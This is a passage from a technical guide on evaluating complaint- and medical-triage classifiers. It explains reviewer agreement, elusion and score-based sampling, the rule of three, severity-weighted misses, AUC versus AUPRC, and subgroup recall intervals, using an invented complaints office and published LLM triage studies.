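Trained readers disagree even when they have examples to follow. For *The Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool*, the research paper behind the manual, Gillespie and Reader gave 14 people with master's-level training in psychology a five-hour course and asked them to rate 125 complaints. The researchers chose the complaints so that every kind of problem appeared at least five times at every level of severity, which a random sample of 125 would almost certainly not have achieved.

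Gillespie and Reader measured agreement beyond chance in two ways, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Gwet's AC1 ranged from 0.69 for safety to 0.91 for respect and patient rights. Fleiss' kappa was lower, between 0.48 and 0.61. The two measures differ because raters mostly agreed that a given problem was absent, and this agreement raises AC1 more than kappa. Gillespie and Reader prefer AC1 for that reason. But an office testing a triage system cares more about whether its reviewers pick out the same serious complaints. If two reviewers each mark 200 of 10,000 complaints as serious and 140 of these are the same, they agree on 98.8% of all complaints, but only 70% of the complaints each reviewer marked as serious were also marked by the other.

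A figure of 70% is realistic in at least one other field. Lawyers often have to search millions of company documents for those relevant to a court case, and they use software for much of the search. According to *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020), if two competent teams review the same documents, each team will mark no more than about 70% of those that the other marks as relevant. Software as good as the second team would therefore have a measured recall of about 70% against the first team's labels. Complaint reviewers may agree more or less often, and an office should measure their agreement before it blames the software for low recall.

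The reviewers should work separately, without knowing which complaints the system escalated. Grossman and Cormack recommend shuffling the documents the software selected with those it excluded, because knowing which group a document came from influences the reviewer's judgment. They cite studies in which even the order of the documents affected reviewers' judgments.

When two reviewers disagree, they can discuss the case, ask a third person to decide, or let the more serious label stand. The last option is the most cautious, but it adds borderline cases to the serious ones, which tends to increase the number of apparent misses. Any of the three can work if the office chooses it before labelling starts. The office also needs to keep both original labels to calculate how often the reviewers agreed.

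Having two people read every complaint is expensive. In *Identifying hot spots for harm and blind spots across the care pathway*, a study of complaints about general practitioners, a second researcher coded 33% of the sample. For a triage test, the second reader should see every complaint that the first one marks as serious, plus a random share of the rest. When serious complaints are rare, even a small error rate can badly distort measured recall. If a reviewer reads all 9,542 unescalated complaints, finds the 36 real misses, and wrongly marks 1% of the ordinary complaints as serious, the 95 false misses make the system's recall appear to be 56% instead of 82%.

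### Expert reading or the office's own decisions

Hendrickx and colleagues took their labels from the inspectorate's own records rather than asking experts to rate complaints with Gillespie and Reader's tool. Such records repeat any oversights by staff and reflect more than a complaint's severity. An inspectorate might take no action because the hospital has already dismissed the nurse, or because no inspector is free.

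One health care provider in the Dutch data had received 11 complaints, none of which the contact point had sent to an inspector. The software labelled 7 of them as severe. Measured against the office's records, those are false alarms, but staff judged complaints one at a time and may have overlooked a pattern. Only an independent reading of the 11 letters could determine whether the software or the staff were right.

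A later decision may also depend on facts that were not in the complaint. If a vague complaint about a care home leads to a visit that uncovers abuse, it is unfair to blame the software for not finding abuse in the text. The outcome still matters for judging the office as a whole, which perhaps should have asked the complainant more questions. It therefore makes sense to test the software against what careful readers can tell from the complaint, and to use outcomes to check the readers. If they marked a complaint "not serious" and it later led to a dismissal or a prosecution, someone should read it again.

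### Subgroups to choose before seeing results

The office should also decide in advance which subgroups it will report on. It could start with the coding form in Gillespie and Reader's manual, which records who complained, the patient's gender, the staff group concerned and the stage of care. For a triage test, the office should add the kind of harm, the channel (telephone, web form or letter), the length of the complaint and, if known, whether the complainant was writing in a second language. Length matters partly because it affects how consistently raters label complaints. In the test with 14 raters, agreement was lower on longer letters for three of the seven categories, although not for safety.

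The reviewers have to record whether each complaint mentions the harm plainly or indirectly as they read it, because no database contains this information. They should do this before they learn what the system did with the complaint. Otherwise they will be tempted to call every missed complaint "indirect", which would inflate the miss rate for indirect complaints.

Choosing the subgroups before seeing the results also guards against mistaking chance differences for real ones. If an office compares 20 separate subgroups that all have the same true miss rate, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one subgroup will look worse than the others. A supplier who chooses the subgroups after seeing the results can also leave out the bad ones.

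### How many serious complaints are enough

Each subgroup needs enough serious complaints of its own, and reviewers who read complaints at random will find them very slowly. In the invented month, only 40 of the 10,000 complaints (0.4%) are both serious and indirect, so reviewers would have to read about 15,000 complaints, or six weeks' worth, to find 60. Gillespie and Reader allowed their raters 20 hours for 125 letters. At that pace, one person would need 2,400 hours to read 15,000 complaints, although a yes-or-no judgment should be much quicker than the full coding those raters did.

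The target of 60 comes from a calculation known as the rule of three. Suppose that a system misses a share *p* of some kind of serious complaint, and that reviewers test it on *n* of them chosen at random. The probability that it catches all *n* is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time, set this probability to 0.05 and take logarithms:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

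n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a system misses none of 60 serious cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time. One miss among the 60 raises that 5% limit to nearly 8%. Showing that the miss rate is under 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss.

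*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* introduces the rule with a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without heart monitors. None of the first 100 patients has had a cardiac arrest, but by the rule the true risk could still be as high as 3%. Drug safety staff use the same calculation for side effects that did not occur in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies within age and gender subgroups. An office must likewise count the cases in each subgroup separately. If 300 serious complaints without a miss include only 10 from second-language writers, they are good evidence about serious complaints overall but very weak evidence about those from second-language writers.

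The rule assumes that the cases are independent and typical of those the system will receive. Six letters from one family about the same fall are not independent, so they count as closer to one case than six.

Finding a bad failure takes far fewer cases than ruling one out. The invented system misses 70% of indirect complaints, so its chance of catching five in a row is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. Someone reading complaints at random would find five of them in about 1,250. An office that cannot collect 60 should still test five or ten, as long as it doesn't treat a clean result as a pass. Even if the system catches all of a random ten, its true miss rate could be about one in four.

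### Sampling the unescalated complaints

Caseworkers already read the 458 complaints that the system escalates, so the extra reading should go to the other 9,542, which contain all the misses. In legal document review, this is called an elusion test. As the law firm Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* explains, lawyers review a random sample of the documents they presumed irrelevant, and the share that turn out to be relevant is the elusion rate. American courts sometimes require this test. A 2023 decision published by FindLaw concerned a dispute over an order for a company called Deal Genius to test the documents that its search terms had not matched.

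The elusion rate is easy to misread because it can be low even when a system misses most serious complaints. In the invented office it is 36 in 9,542, or 0.38%, but a system that escalated nothing would have a rate of only 2%, because only 2% of complaints are serious. Grossman and Cormack make the same objection and conclude that the rate by itself is useless. It has to be converted into a number of misses and compared with the number of serious complaints the system caught.

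Suppose the office reads a random 500 of the 9,542. It will find about two misses on average, and about one time in seven it will find none. By the rule of three, a sample of 500 with no misses is still consistent with an elusion rate as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, which is about 57 misses a month. With 164 serious complaints caught and 57 missed, recall would be 74%, so a sample with no misses is compatible with any recall from 74% to 100%.

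Some legal teams stop reviewing as soon as a sample contains no relevant documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls this test "accept on zero" and warns that repeating it until a sample passes makes the result over-optimistic.

Another common mistake is to read a sample's margin of error as a percentage of the relevant documents rather than of all the documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately samples can measure recall. Vendors typically promise a margin of plus or minus 2% from a sample of about 2,400 documents. For the 9,542 unescalated complaints, that would be 191 complaints, nearly as many as all the serious complaints in the month. The real margin is narrower when serious cases are this rare, but still much wider than 2% of the misses.

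Grossman and Cormack's own protocol samples 1,600 of the documents that the software excluded. If none is relevant, they conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 0.23% of the excluded documents are. The rule of three would give 0.19%, but they use a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider. In the invented office, 0.23% would be 22 misses.

### Sampling by score

If the system gives each complaint a probability of being serious, the office can use these probabilities to decide which complaints to label. Misses are more common just below the threshold than far below it. Suppose the 1,000 unescalated complaints with the highest probabilities include 20 of the 36 misses, and the other 8,542 include 16. The office can still label 500 complaints, but take 300 from the first group and 200 from the second.

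| Part | Complaints | True misses | Labelled | Misses found, on average | Each miss found stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 20 | 300 | 6 | 3.3 |
| All the rest | 8,542 | 16 | 200 | 0.4 | 43 |

The last column is the number of complaints in each part divided by the number labelled. It supplies the weights for estimating the total:

estimated misses = (1,000/300) × misses found in the first part + (8,542/200) × misses found in the second part

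Suppose reviewers find six misses in the first part and none in the second. The estimate is then 20 misses and 89% recall. If they find one miss in the second part, the estimate rises to 63 misses and recall falls to 72%. The true figures are 36 misses and 82% recall. Over many months the estimates would average out correctly, but in about two months out of three the reviewers will find nothing in the second part, and the system will probably look better than it is.

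Sampling by score doesn't automatically give a better estimate. With these numbers, the typical error (one standard deviation) is about 27 misses, roughly the same as for a plain random sample of 500. The advantage is that reviewers find about six misses instead of two and can study what went wrong in each. An office that mainly wants a good estimate should take more of its sample from far below the threshold. Labelling 140 complaints in the first part and 360 in the second would cut the typical error to about 22 misses.

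It would be a serious mistake to read only the complaints just below the threshold. The system gave the other 16 missed complaints low scores, so reading near the threshold won't find them. A letter like the one about the glasses could easily be among them.

Grossman and Cormack's protocol uses the same kind of weighting but groups documents by how they were handled. It samples 400 that reviewers marked relevant, 400 that reviewers marked irrelevant, and 1,600 that the software excluded before anyone read them. The final recall therefore reflects mistakes made by people as well as by the software. A complaints office needs to measure both, since a caseworker can dismiss a serious complaint that the system correctly escalated.

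### Recall measured from escalated complaints

An office that checks only the complaints the system escalated will find 164 serious ones and measure recall as 164/164, or 100%, because the system caught all of them. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors do the definitive examination mainly on patients whose first test was positive, so the illnesses that test missed aren't counted.

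Offices rarely make this mistake in its pure form, but weaker versions are just as misleading. Suppose four of the 36 overlooked families write again and the office discovers its error. Recall now appears to be 164/168, or 98%. The families who write again are probably not typical either, since people who are afraid of staff or unsure of what they saw may well give up after one letter. The bias can also return after a proper sample if the office adds the six misses from the sampling by score to the 164 caught complaints without weighting them, which gives a recall of 96%.

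Grossman and Cormack describe a famous 1985 study in which Blair and Maron asked lawyers and paralegals to search for documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Precision was 79%, so most of the documents they saw were relevant, and they could not see the relevant documents their searches had missed.

### Keyword searches and invented complaints

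Searching old complaints for words such as *hit*, *bleeding* or *overdose* is a quicker way to collect serious ones. Such searches are good at finding individual misses. Grossman and Cormack recommend extra keyword searches among the documents a review has excluded, because a small minority of the relevant documents may be unlike the rest and very important. They would call a review deficient if it systematically left those out, whatever its recall.

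But keyword searches cannot show how common misses are, because the cases they find are likely to be the easier ones. Suppose a search of the invented month finds 120 of the 160 plainly stated serious complaints and 4 of the 40 indirect ones. The system catches 95% of the plainly stated complaints and 30% of the indirect ones, so its expected recall is 93% on this test set, compared with 82% on all serious complaints. The true gap could be larger, since a classifier built on word counts may rely on the same words the reviewers searched for.

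Serious complaints from past investigations have a similar bias, because somebody noticed them at the time.

Invented complaints can cover dangers that don't yet appear in the office's records, such as a cancer drug injected in the wrong place, and their writer knows the correct label. If the system misses an invented complaint that a real person could plausibly have written, it has a real weakness. The office learns much less if the system catches them all, because the writer may not have thought of the wordings that real complainants use. An office can't work out a miss rate for real complaints from invented ones, so it should report the results for each separately.

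### A test set with 26 emergencies

Zhou and Li combined keyword searches with AI labelling in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (May 2026). They tested AI models on messages that patients had sent to an online medical service. The models had to choose between self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care.

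The researchers expected emergencies to be rare among the 110,163 usable messages, so they searched for them. A message gained points for phrases such as "crushing chest pain" and for phrases in the doctor's reply such as "call 911". Using the reply was a good idea because it could bring in emergencies that patients had described in unusual words. The models did not receive the replies. However, messages lost priority if they contained words such as "had", "was" or "ago", which were meant to identify past illnesses. Someone who writes *my husband had chest pain an hour ago and now he looks grey* uses two of these words to describe an ongoing emergency. Even after this search, only 26 of the 300 messages in the final test set were emergencies.

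Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each message a first label. Two researchers then reviewed all 300 using a written guideline and changed 114 of the labels, or 38%. An office that lets an AI model label its test set without such a review could be measuring its system against many wrong answers. No clinician checked the revised labels, and because Zhou and Li did not keep the two reviewers' separate labels, they could not calculate how often the reviewers agreed. The guideline also told reviewers to choose the higher level in borderline cases, so some of the 26 emergencies may be debatable.

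GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had no severe under-triage, which the study defines as a rating at least two levels too low. All four are far less capable than the best models of late 2026. However, the result covers only 26 emergencies, which limits how reassuring it is. That number can be inferred from the rates for two simpler classifiers, 0.308 and 0.269, which match 8/26 and 7/26 but no whole number out of 300, or out of the 63 messages in the two most urgent classes.

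No failures in 26 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/26, or 11.5%, by the rule of three, and 10.9% by the exact calculation. These results therefore do not rule out that one of the models would send about one emergency in nine to a routine appointment or to self-care. The published confidence intervals do not show this, because they run from 0.000 to 0.000. Zhou and Li calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. If the existing results contain no failures, neither will any of the new samples. The researchers warn that the zero is not a safety guarantee and point to the small number of emergencies.

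A rating one level too low can also be dangerous. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 17 of the 26 emergencies and Llama3.1-8B recognised 11. Neither model rated any emergency two levels too low, so they must have assigned the ones they missed (9 and 15, respectively) to a clinician's review within 24 to 48 hours, which is far too late for someone having a heart attack.

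## Measuring misses by severity and by group

A test report that only counts misses treats them all as equally harmful. It should also show the triage level each complaint needed and the level the system gave it.

### True severity against assigned severity

Suppose that 50 of the invented office's 200 serious complaints involve somebody who may be in immediate danger, and that the system sorts complaints into three levels. As before, it escalates 164 of the 200 and misses 36.

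| True level | Rated immediate danger | Rated other serious | Rated not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | 28 | 10 | 12 | 50 |
| Other serious | 14 | 112 | 24 | 150 |
| Not serious | 20 | 274 | 9,506 | 9,800 |

Each row gives the recall for one level. The system correctly rates 28 of the 50 immediate-danger complaints (56%) and 112 of the 150 other serious ones (75%). Both are below the overall recall of 82% because a complaint given the wrong serious level counts as an error here, even though it still reaches the serious-cases desk.

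The same table gives two more rates:

under-triage rate = (10 + 12 + 24) / 200 = 23%

severe under-triage rate = 12 / 50 = 24%

Only the 50 immediate-danger complaints can be severely under-triaged, because only they can be rated two levels too low. If a supplier divides the same 12 errors by all 10,000 complaints, the rate is 0.12%. An office should therefore ask for the counts behind every percentage.

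The office may also want to weight misses by harm. Suppose a new version misses 30 serious complaints instead of 36, but 16 of them involve immediate danger instead of 12. Recall rises from 82% to 85%. But if the office gives a missed immediate-danger complaint a weight of 20 and any other miss a weight of 5, total harm rises from 360 to 390. The new version has four more immediate-danger misses and ten fewer others, so it is worse if an immediate-danger miss is more than 2.5 times as bad as any other miss.

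These weights are a value judgment, and the office should choose them before it sees the results. It should also publish the full table, so that people who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

### Critical bug reports rated one level too low

*Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, from October 2026, breaks down results by severity for 2,000 software bug reports, of which 495 were Critical. The other levels were Major, Minor and Trivial. The study further trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, two language models small enough to run on a laptop, and CodeBERT, which is about sixty times smaller. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four levels, each counted equally.

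| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Critical reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 52.7% | 0.526 | 64% |
| CodeBERT | 51.8% | 0.518 | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 51.8% | 0.485 | 31% |

Macro-F1 ranks the three models in the reverse order of how well they find Critical reports. Qwen's macro-F1 is low largely because it rated most Minor reports as Trivial, which matters little for safety. CodeBERT and Qwen have the same accuracy, yet their miss rates for Critical reports differ by 22 percentage points.

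Llama 3 put 293 of its 318 missed Critical reports only one level down, at Major. A team that reviewed everything Llama 3 rated Major or above would see 95% of the Critical reports but would have to read 57% of all reports. With CodeBERT, the same policy would catch 84% and require reading 47%. The test set had roughly equal numbers of reports at each level, but Major reports are much more common in the full database. With the database's mix, the study estimates that the team would have to read 74% of all reports using Llama 3 and 62% using CodeBERT.

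Some of these misses may be errors in the recorded severity. Earlier research cited in the study found that about half of duplicate reports of the same bug had different severities.

### Better scores and more missed emergencies

Macro-F1 can also improve while a system misses more urgent cases. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on medical conversations where the patient reveals facts in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend non-urgent care or recommend urgent care. GPT-5.5 classified the models' replies. Two human reviewers checked 120 of its classifications; one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%.

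The researchers ran 269 stages twice, first with only the patient's words and then with a short instruction to answer briefly and safely, give the appropriate next action, and say clearly at the start if urgent care was needed. The table shows the results without and with the instruction. Over-triage means recommending a higher level of care than needed. Both triage rates are percentages of all 269 stages.

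| Model | Macro-F1 | Over-triage | Under-triage | Urgent cases missed, of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5 → 63.4 | 42.4 → 21.2 | 5.6 → 14.9 | 8 → 12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.2 → 60.5 | 40.1 → 32.3 | 14.9 → 4.8 | 9 → 10 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.2 → 60.0 | 29.0 → 29.7 | 29.0 → 8.6 | 13 → 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.7 → 58.8 | 32.7 → 33.1 | 17.5 → 4.8 | 10 → 7 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 44.7 → 56.8 | 44.2 → 33.1 | 4.5 → 6.7 | 3 → 10 |
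| MedGemma 27B | 49.1 → 56.4 | 30.1 → 28.3 | 20.4 → 10.8 | 12 → 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.1 → 51.0 | 44.6 → 39.0 | 7.4 → 4.1 | 3 → 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.2 → 50.3 | 34.9 → 39.4 | 17.5 → 4.5 | 8 → 5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 31.2 → 50.2 | 25.7 → 25.7 | 41.6 → 23.4 | 44 → 29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.4 → 49.6 | 30.1 → 34.9 | 19.0 → 11.5 | 19 → 13 |
| Gemini Pro | 34.6 → 46.9 | 7.1 → 11.2 | 56.5 → 42.8 | 23 → 19 |

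The instruction raised macro-F1 for 10 of the 11 models, but five of those 10 missed more of the urgent cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best macro-F1 with the instruction, yet missed four more urgent cases than without it. Llama 4 Scout was the only model whose macro-F1 fell, and it missed six fewer urgent cases. Most of these changes are small enough to be chance, although Gemini Flash Lite's increase from 3 to 10 missed cases is harder to attribute to chance.

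Counting only urgent misses would also hide other errors. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 57% of the stages that did not call for it. Gemini Pro did so in only 15%, but it failed to recommend professional care in 64% of the stages that called for it.

The researchers limited replies to about 225 words, which may have cut off wordy models before they reached their recommendation. This probably affected the runs without the instruction more, so the comparison may overstate how much the instruction helped. The leading labs have since released stronger models.

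### Scores that depend on ranking

AUC is the chance that a system scores a random serious complaint higher than a random ordinary one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. But a triage system altered this way would never give a complaint a probability above 1%, so with a threshold of 10% it would escalate nothing. An office therefore can't learn from the AUC how many serious complaints the system misses at the threshold it uses.

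Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) when serious cases are rare. This curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, calls AUPRC "far more informative" than AUC at low prevalence, because the many correctly dismissed cases can make AUC misleadingly high.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this common advice is wrong. They show that the two measures can be written in nearly the same form:

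AUC = 1 − average of (false alarm rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false alarm rate / share of all cases above the threshold)

Both formulas average over thresholds set at the score of each serious case. Few cases score above a high threshold, so the division in the second formula gives much more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking.

If a system ranks ten complaints from highest score to lowest and the two serious ones come second and ninth, moving either up one place raises the AUC by 0.06. But moving the second to first raises the AUPRC from 0.36 to 0.61, while moving the ninth to eighth raises it only to 0.38. A developer who works to improve AUPRC will therefore concentrate on serious complaints that the system already ranks near the top, rather than on the missed ones further down.

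Optimising for AUPRC can also favour some groups over others. If serious cases are more common in one group, that group's cases tend to have higher scores. McDermott and colleagues prove that, as prevalence in the other group approaches zero, the single correction that most improves AUPRC will almost certainly be in the higher-prevalence group. The proof assumes that the system's probabilities for the low-prevalence group are exactly right.

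They also simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. Choosing changes that raised the AUC improved the ranking in both groups, but choosing those that raised the AUPRC favoured the 5% group and, in the more realistic version, made the ranking in the 1% group worse. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more as the difference in prevalence grew.

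The researchers also found 424 publications claiming that AUPRC is better for rare outcomes. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Van Calster and colleagues also prefer AUC, partly because AUPRC ignores correctly dismissed cases and has no clear interpretation. The European guidance has a point about communication, since a reader who sees only a high AUC may not expect most flags to be false alarms, but printing the precision next to the AUC would fix that. For an office that mainly fears misses, McDermott and colleagues have the better argument.

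AUPRC is also a poor way to compare groups, because its chance level depends on prevalence. A system that ranks complaints at random will score about 0.10 in a group where 10% of complaints are serious and 0.01 where 1% are. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) simulated random predictions and found that chance-level F1 shifts with prevalence too. AUC averaged about 0.5, but when one class was very rare, a single run could reach about 0.75 by chance. A high AUC for a group with only a few serious complaints may therefore be due to chance.

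*AUC is not the problem*, a reply to critics of AUC, warns that replacing it with accuracy could lead to worse outcomes for the people affected. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUC together with a check of whether the predicted probabilities match what happened, a plot of the probabilities for cases with and without the outcome, and a measure that accounts for the consequences of errors. Of the 32 measures they assessed, only F1 failed both of their tests, because it can reward wrong probabilities and does not properly reflect the consequences of errors.

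### Recall for each group, with its interval

The invented office's counts are exact for one month, but it wants to know how the system will do in future months, so each recall needs an interval. Wilson's formula works well for small groups. With *p* for the recall, *n* for the number of serious complaints and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

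The textbook confidence interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width when a system catches every case in a group, even if the group has very few cases.

To split the indirect complaints by language, suppose that second-language writers sent 10 of the 40 and that the system caught 2 of those.

| Serious complaints | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly stated | 152 of 160 | 95% | 90% to 97% |
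| Indirect | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| Indirect, first language | 10 of 30 | 33% | 19% to 51% |
| Indirect, second language | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| Indirect, second language, by telephone | 1 of 4 | 25% | 5% to 70% |

The gap between plain and indirect complaints is 65 points, with an interval of about 49 to 77, so chance doesn't plausibly explain it. The gap between first-language and second-language writers is 13 points, but its interval runs from 36 points in favour of first-language writers to 21 points in favour of second-language writers. One month of complaints is too little data to tell whether the system does worse on indirect complaints from second-language writers. The office should write "unknown" in its report, because "no significant difference" is easy to misread as "no difference". All of these intervals would be wider if the office read only a sample of the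 unescalated complaints.

CARE-Bench has the same problem with real models. The models missed 21.5% of urgent cases when patients wrote for themselves and 65.9% when a parent wrote. They missed 100% of urgent cases in children (a separate category from infants and adolescents), but this estimate is unreliable because the test included only 11 stages about children, few of them urgent. The figure for parents comes from only four urgent messages given to 11 models, with 29 misses in 44 answers. If all 11 models fail on the same message, that is evidence of one difficult message, not 11 independent failures. Hua and colleagues warn that these results are descriptive and that readers should be cautious about the child and caregiver groups. The sensible next step is to collect more urgent messages from parents.

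### The worst group

Worst-group recall is the lowest recall among the groups an office chooses to measure. In the invented office, it is 30% if the groups are plain and indirect complaints. Unlike overall recall, it can't be high just because the system does well on a large, easy group.

But with many small groups, chance alone will make one look bad. Suppose the office has ten groups with 20 serious complaints each, and the system's true recall is 82% in every one. On average, the worst group will have a measured recall of about 68% and the best about 94%, a gap of 26 points.

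Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all the common summaries of differences between groups have this problem, including the gap between best and worst. They propose measuring the spread between groups by its variance and subtracting the part that chance would produce:

true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average sampling variance

For a group with recall *p* and *n* serious cases, the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n. In the ten-group example it is 0.82 × 0.18 / 20 = 0.0074, so chance alone gives the recalls a standard deviation of about 8.6 percentage points. Resampling the data, the usual way to calculate an interval, adds more chance variation, which the researchers also subtract.

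The correction changed the conclusion for a model that uses American census records to predict whether a person has a high income. Recall appeared to differ significantly by race and by age without the correction, but the corrected intervals for those differences included zero.

The corrected variance does not identify which group is doing badly, so an office should also report the recall and interval for each group.

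### Correcting for many comparisons

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest guard against chance findings, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 20 groups, each p-value must be at or below 0.25%. Holm's method, which the bug-report study uses, is less strict. It tests the smallest p-value against 5% divided by 20, the next against 5% divided by 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

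Either correction reduces false alarms about groups but makes real problems harder to find. Suppose a group has ten serious complaints and the system's true recall for it is 50%, compared with 82% for everyone else. At the 5% significance level, the office needs to see at least five misses to flag the group, and it has a 62% chance of seeing them. At the 0.25% level, it needs at least seven, and the chance falls to 17%.

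Whether to correct for the number of comparisons depends on what the office will do with the result. An uncorrected list is fine for deciding which group's letters to reread, since a false alarm wastes only an afternoon. Before announcing that a system disadvantages a group, the office should make the correction or confirm the result on new complaints. The difference between plain and indirect complaints is large enough to remain significant after any of these corrections.

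### Borrowing information from other groups

Groups with few cases often disappear from reports. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that evaluators tend to drop them or merge them into a category such as "other", even when the people in it have little in common. The alternative is pooling, which combines a small group's own result with information from other groups:

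pooled recall = w × the group's own recall + (1 − w) × the recall predicted from other groups

w = V / (V + d)

Here *d* is the sampling variance of the group's measured recall, and *V* is how much true recall varies between groups around the prediction. A group with few cases has a large *d*, so its measured recall gets little weight.

Recall for the ten indirect complaints from second-language writers is 20%, so the sampling variance is 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016. If true recall typically differs from the prediction by 10 points, *V* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.38. An office that uses the overall recall of 82% as the prediction gets a pooled recall of 58%, which makes a very bad result look mediocre. If it instead uses the 30% recall for all indirect complaints, it gets 26%.

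According to *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), a study of pooling in clinical trials, the same bias is likely to be larger for groups that differ from the rest. In triage, these are often the groups an office most needs to find.

Good predictions also mattered more than pooling in tests by Kawano, Li and Parker (2026, *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*). They estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded answers per type. Pooling alone hardly improved on plain averages, which had a typical error of 8.2 points. When they also used earlier models' results on the same questions and information about which types of task were related, the error fell to 5.9 points.

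In a second test, on users' ratings of chatbot replies, the method the researchers selected roughly halved the width of the intervals for the groups with the least data. They stress that the best way to pool differs between datasets, so an office has to check which works best on its own data. In the first test, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time, but this is an average over all groups, and coverage could be lower for an unusual group. Neither test measured recall for rare events.

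An office that reports pooled estimates should print the raw counts beside them. An entry such as "Pooled recall 58%, caught 2 of 10" would at least prompt readers to question the estimate.

### When one group's cases are harder to recognise

Unequal recall does not prove that a system treats a group unfairly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose cases differ.

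Suppose two groups each send 1,000 complaints, of which 50 are serious. In each group, 50 complaints look alarming. In the first group, 40 of those are serious, but in the second only 20 are, and the other 30 serious complaints look ordinary. A system that estimates every probability correctly and escalates the alarming complaints would have a recall of 80% for the first group and 40% for the second. No other system could do better with the same information. To equalise recall, the office would have to leave half of the first group's alarming complaints unread or read about 630 more from the second group.

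Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend a second comparison that adjusts for differences between the groups' cases. Suppose the invented system caught all 10 plainly stated serious complaints from second-language writers and 2 of their 10 indirect ones. Its recall for this group would be 60%, compared with 82% overall. If half of all serious complaints were indirect, as in this group, overall recall would be the average of 95% for plainly stated complaints and 30% for indirect ones, or 62.5%, so the mix of cases explains almost the whole gap.

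This helps decide what to fix, since it suggests working on how the system handles indirect complaints rather than second-language English. The gap still matters, because the system missed 8 of the group's 20 serious complaints. Those people are no safer for the fact that it would have done equally badly with the same kind of letter from first-language writers.

Pfohl and colleagues also warn that the adjusted comparison can make a bad model look acceptable. If a system's output depends only on the text, adjusting for the text can remove the gap between groups, however poor the system is. The unadjusted gap could still come from a fault the developer could fix, such as too few indirect complaints in the training data.

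They also suggest checking the probabilities within each group. Suppose that, of the complaints the system gives a 10% chance of being serious, 10% of those from first-language writers and 25% of those from second-language writers turn out to be serious. The system then underestimates the risk for the second group. But a useless system can pass this check by giving every complaint its group's average probability, which would be correct on average but would never distinguish a serious complaint from a minor one. Both methods can also fail if the test data are not representative, for instance because the office labelled only the complaints that somebody had already noticed.

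How much the objection excuses a triage system depends on where the labels came from. If "serious" means that a complaint later led to a dispute or a dismissal, the text may not contain enough information to predict it, and some groups' cases may really be harder. But if reviewers labelled the complaints from the text alone, the text did contain enough information. An office can test this by giving the 40 indirect complaints, mixed with ordinary ones, to caseworkers who have not seen the labels. If the caseworkers pick out 35 and the system catches only 12, people can recognise most of the complaints from the text, and the fault lies with the system.

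## Finding failing groups that nobody named in advance

The invented office can calculate recall by language or channel only because it recorded both for each complaint. Suppose the system also does badly on complaints about temporary agency staff, catching 46% of the serious ones compared with 86% of all other serious complaints. The office's records have no field that identifies these complaints. If they make up a tenth of the serious complaints in every row of the table, every row will show a recall of 82%, so the table will not reveal the problem.

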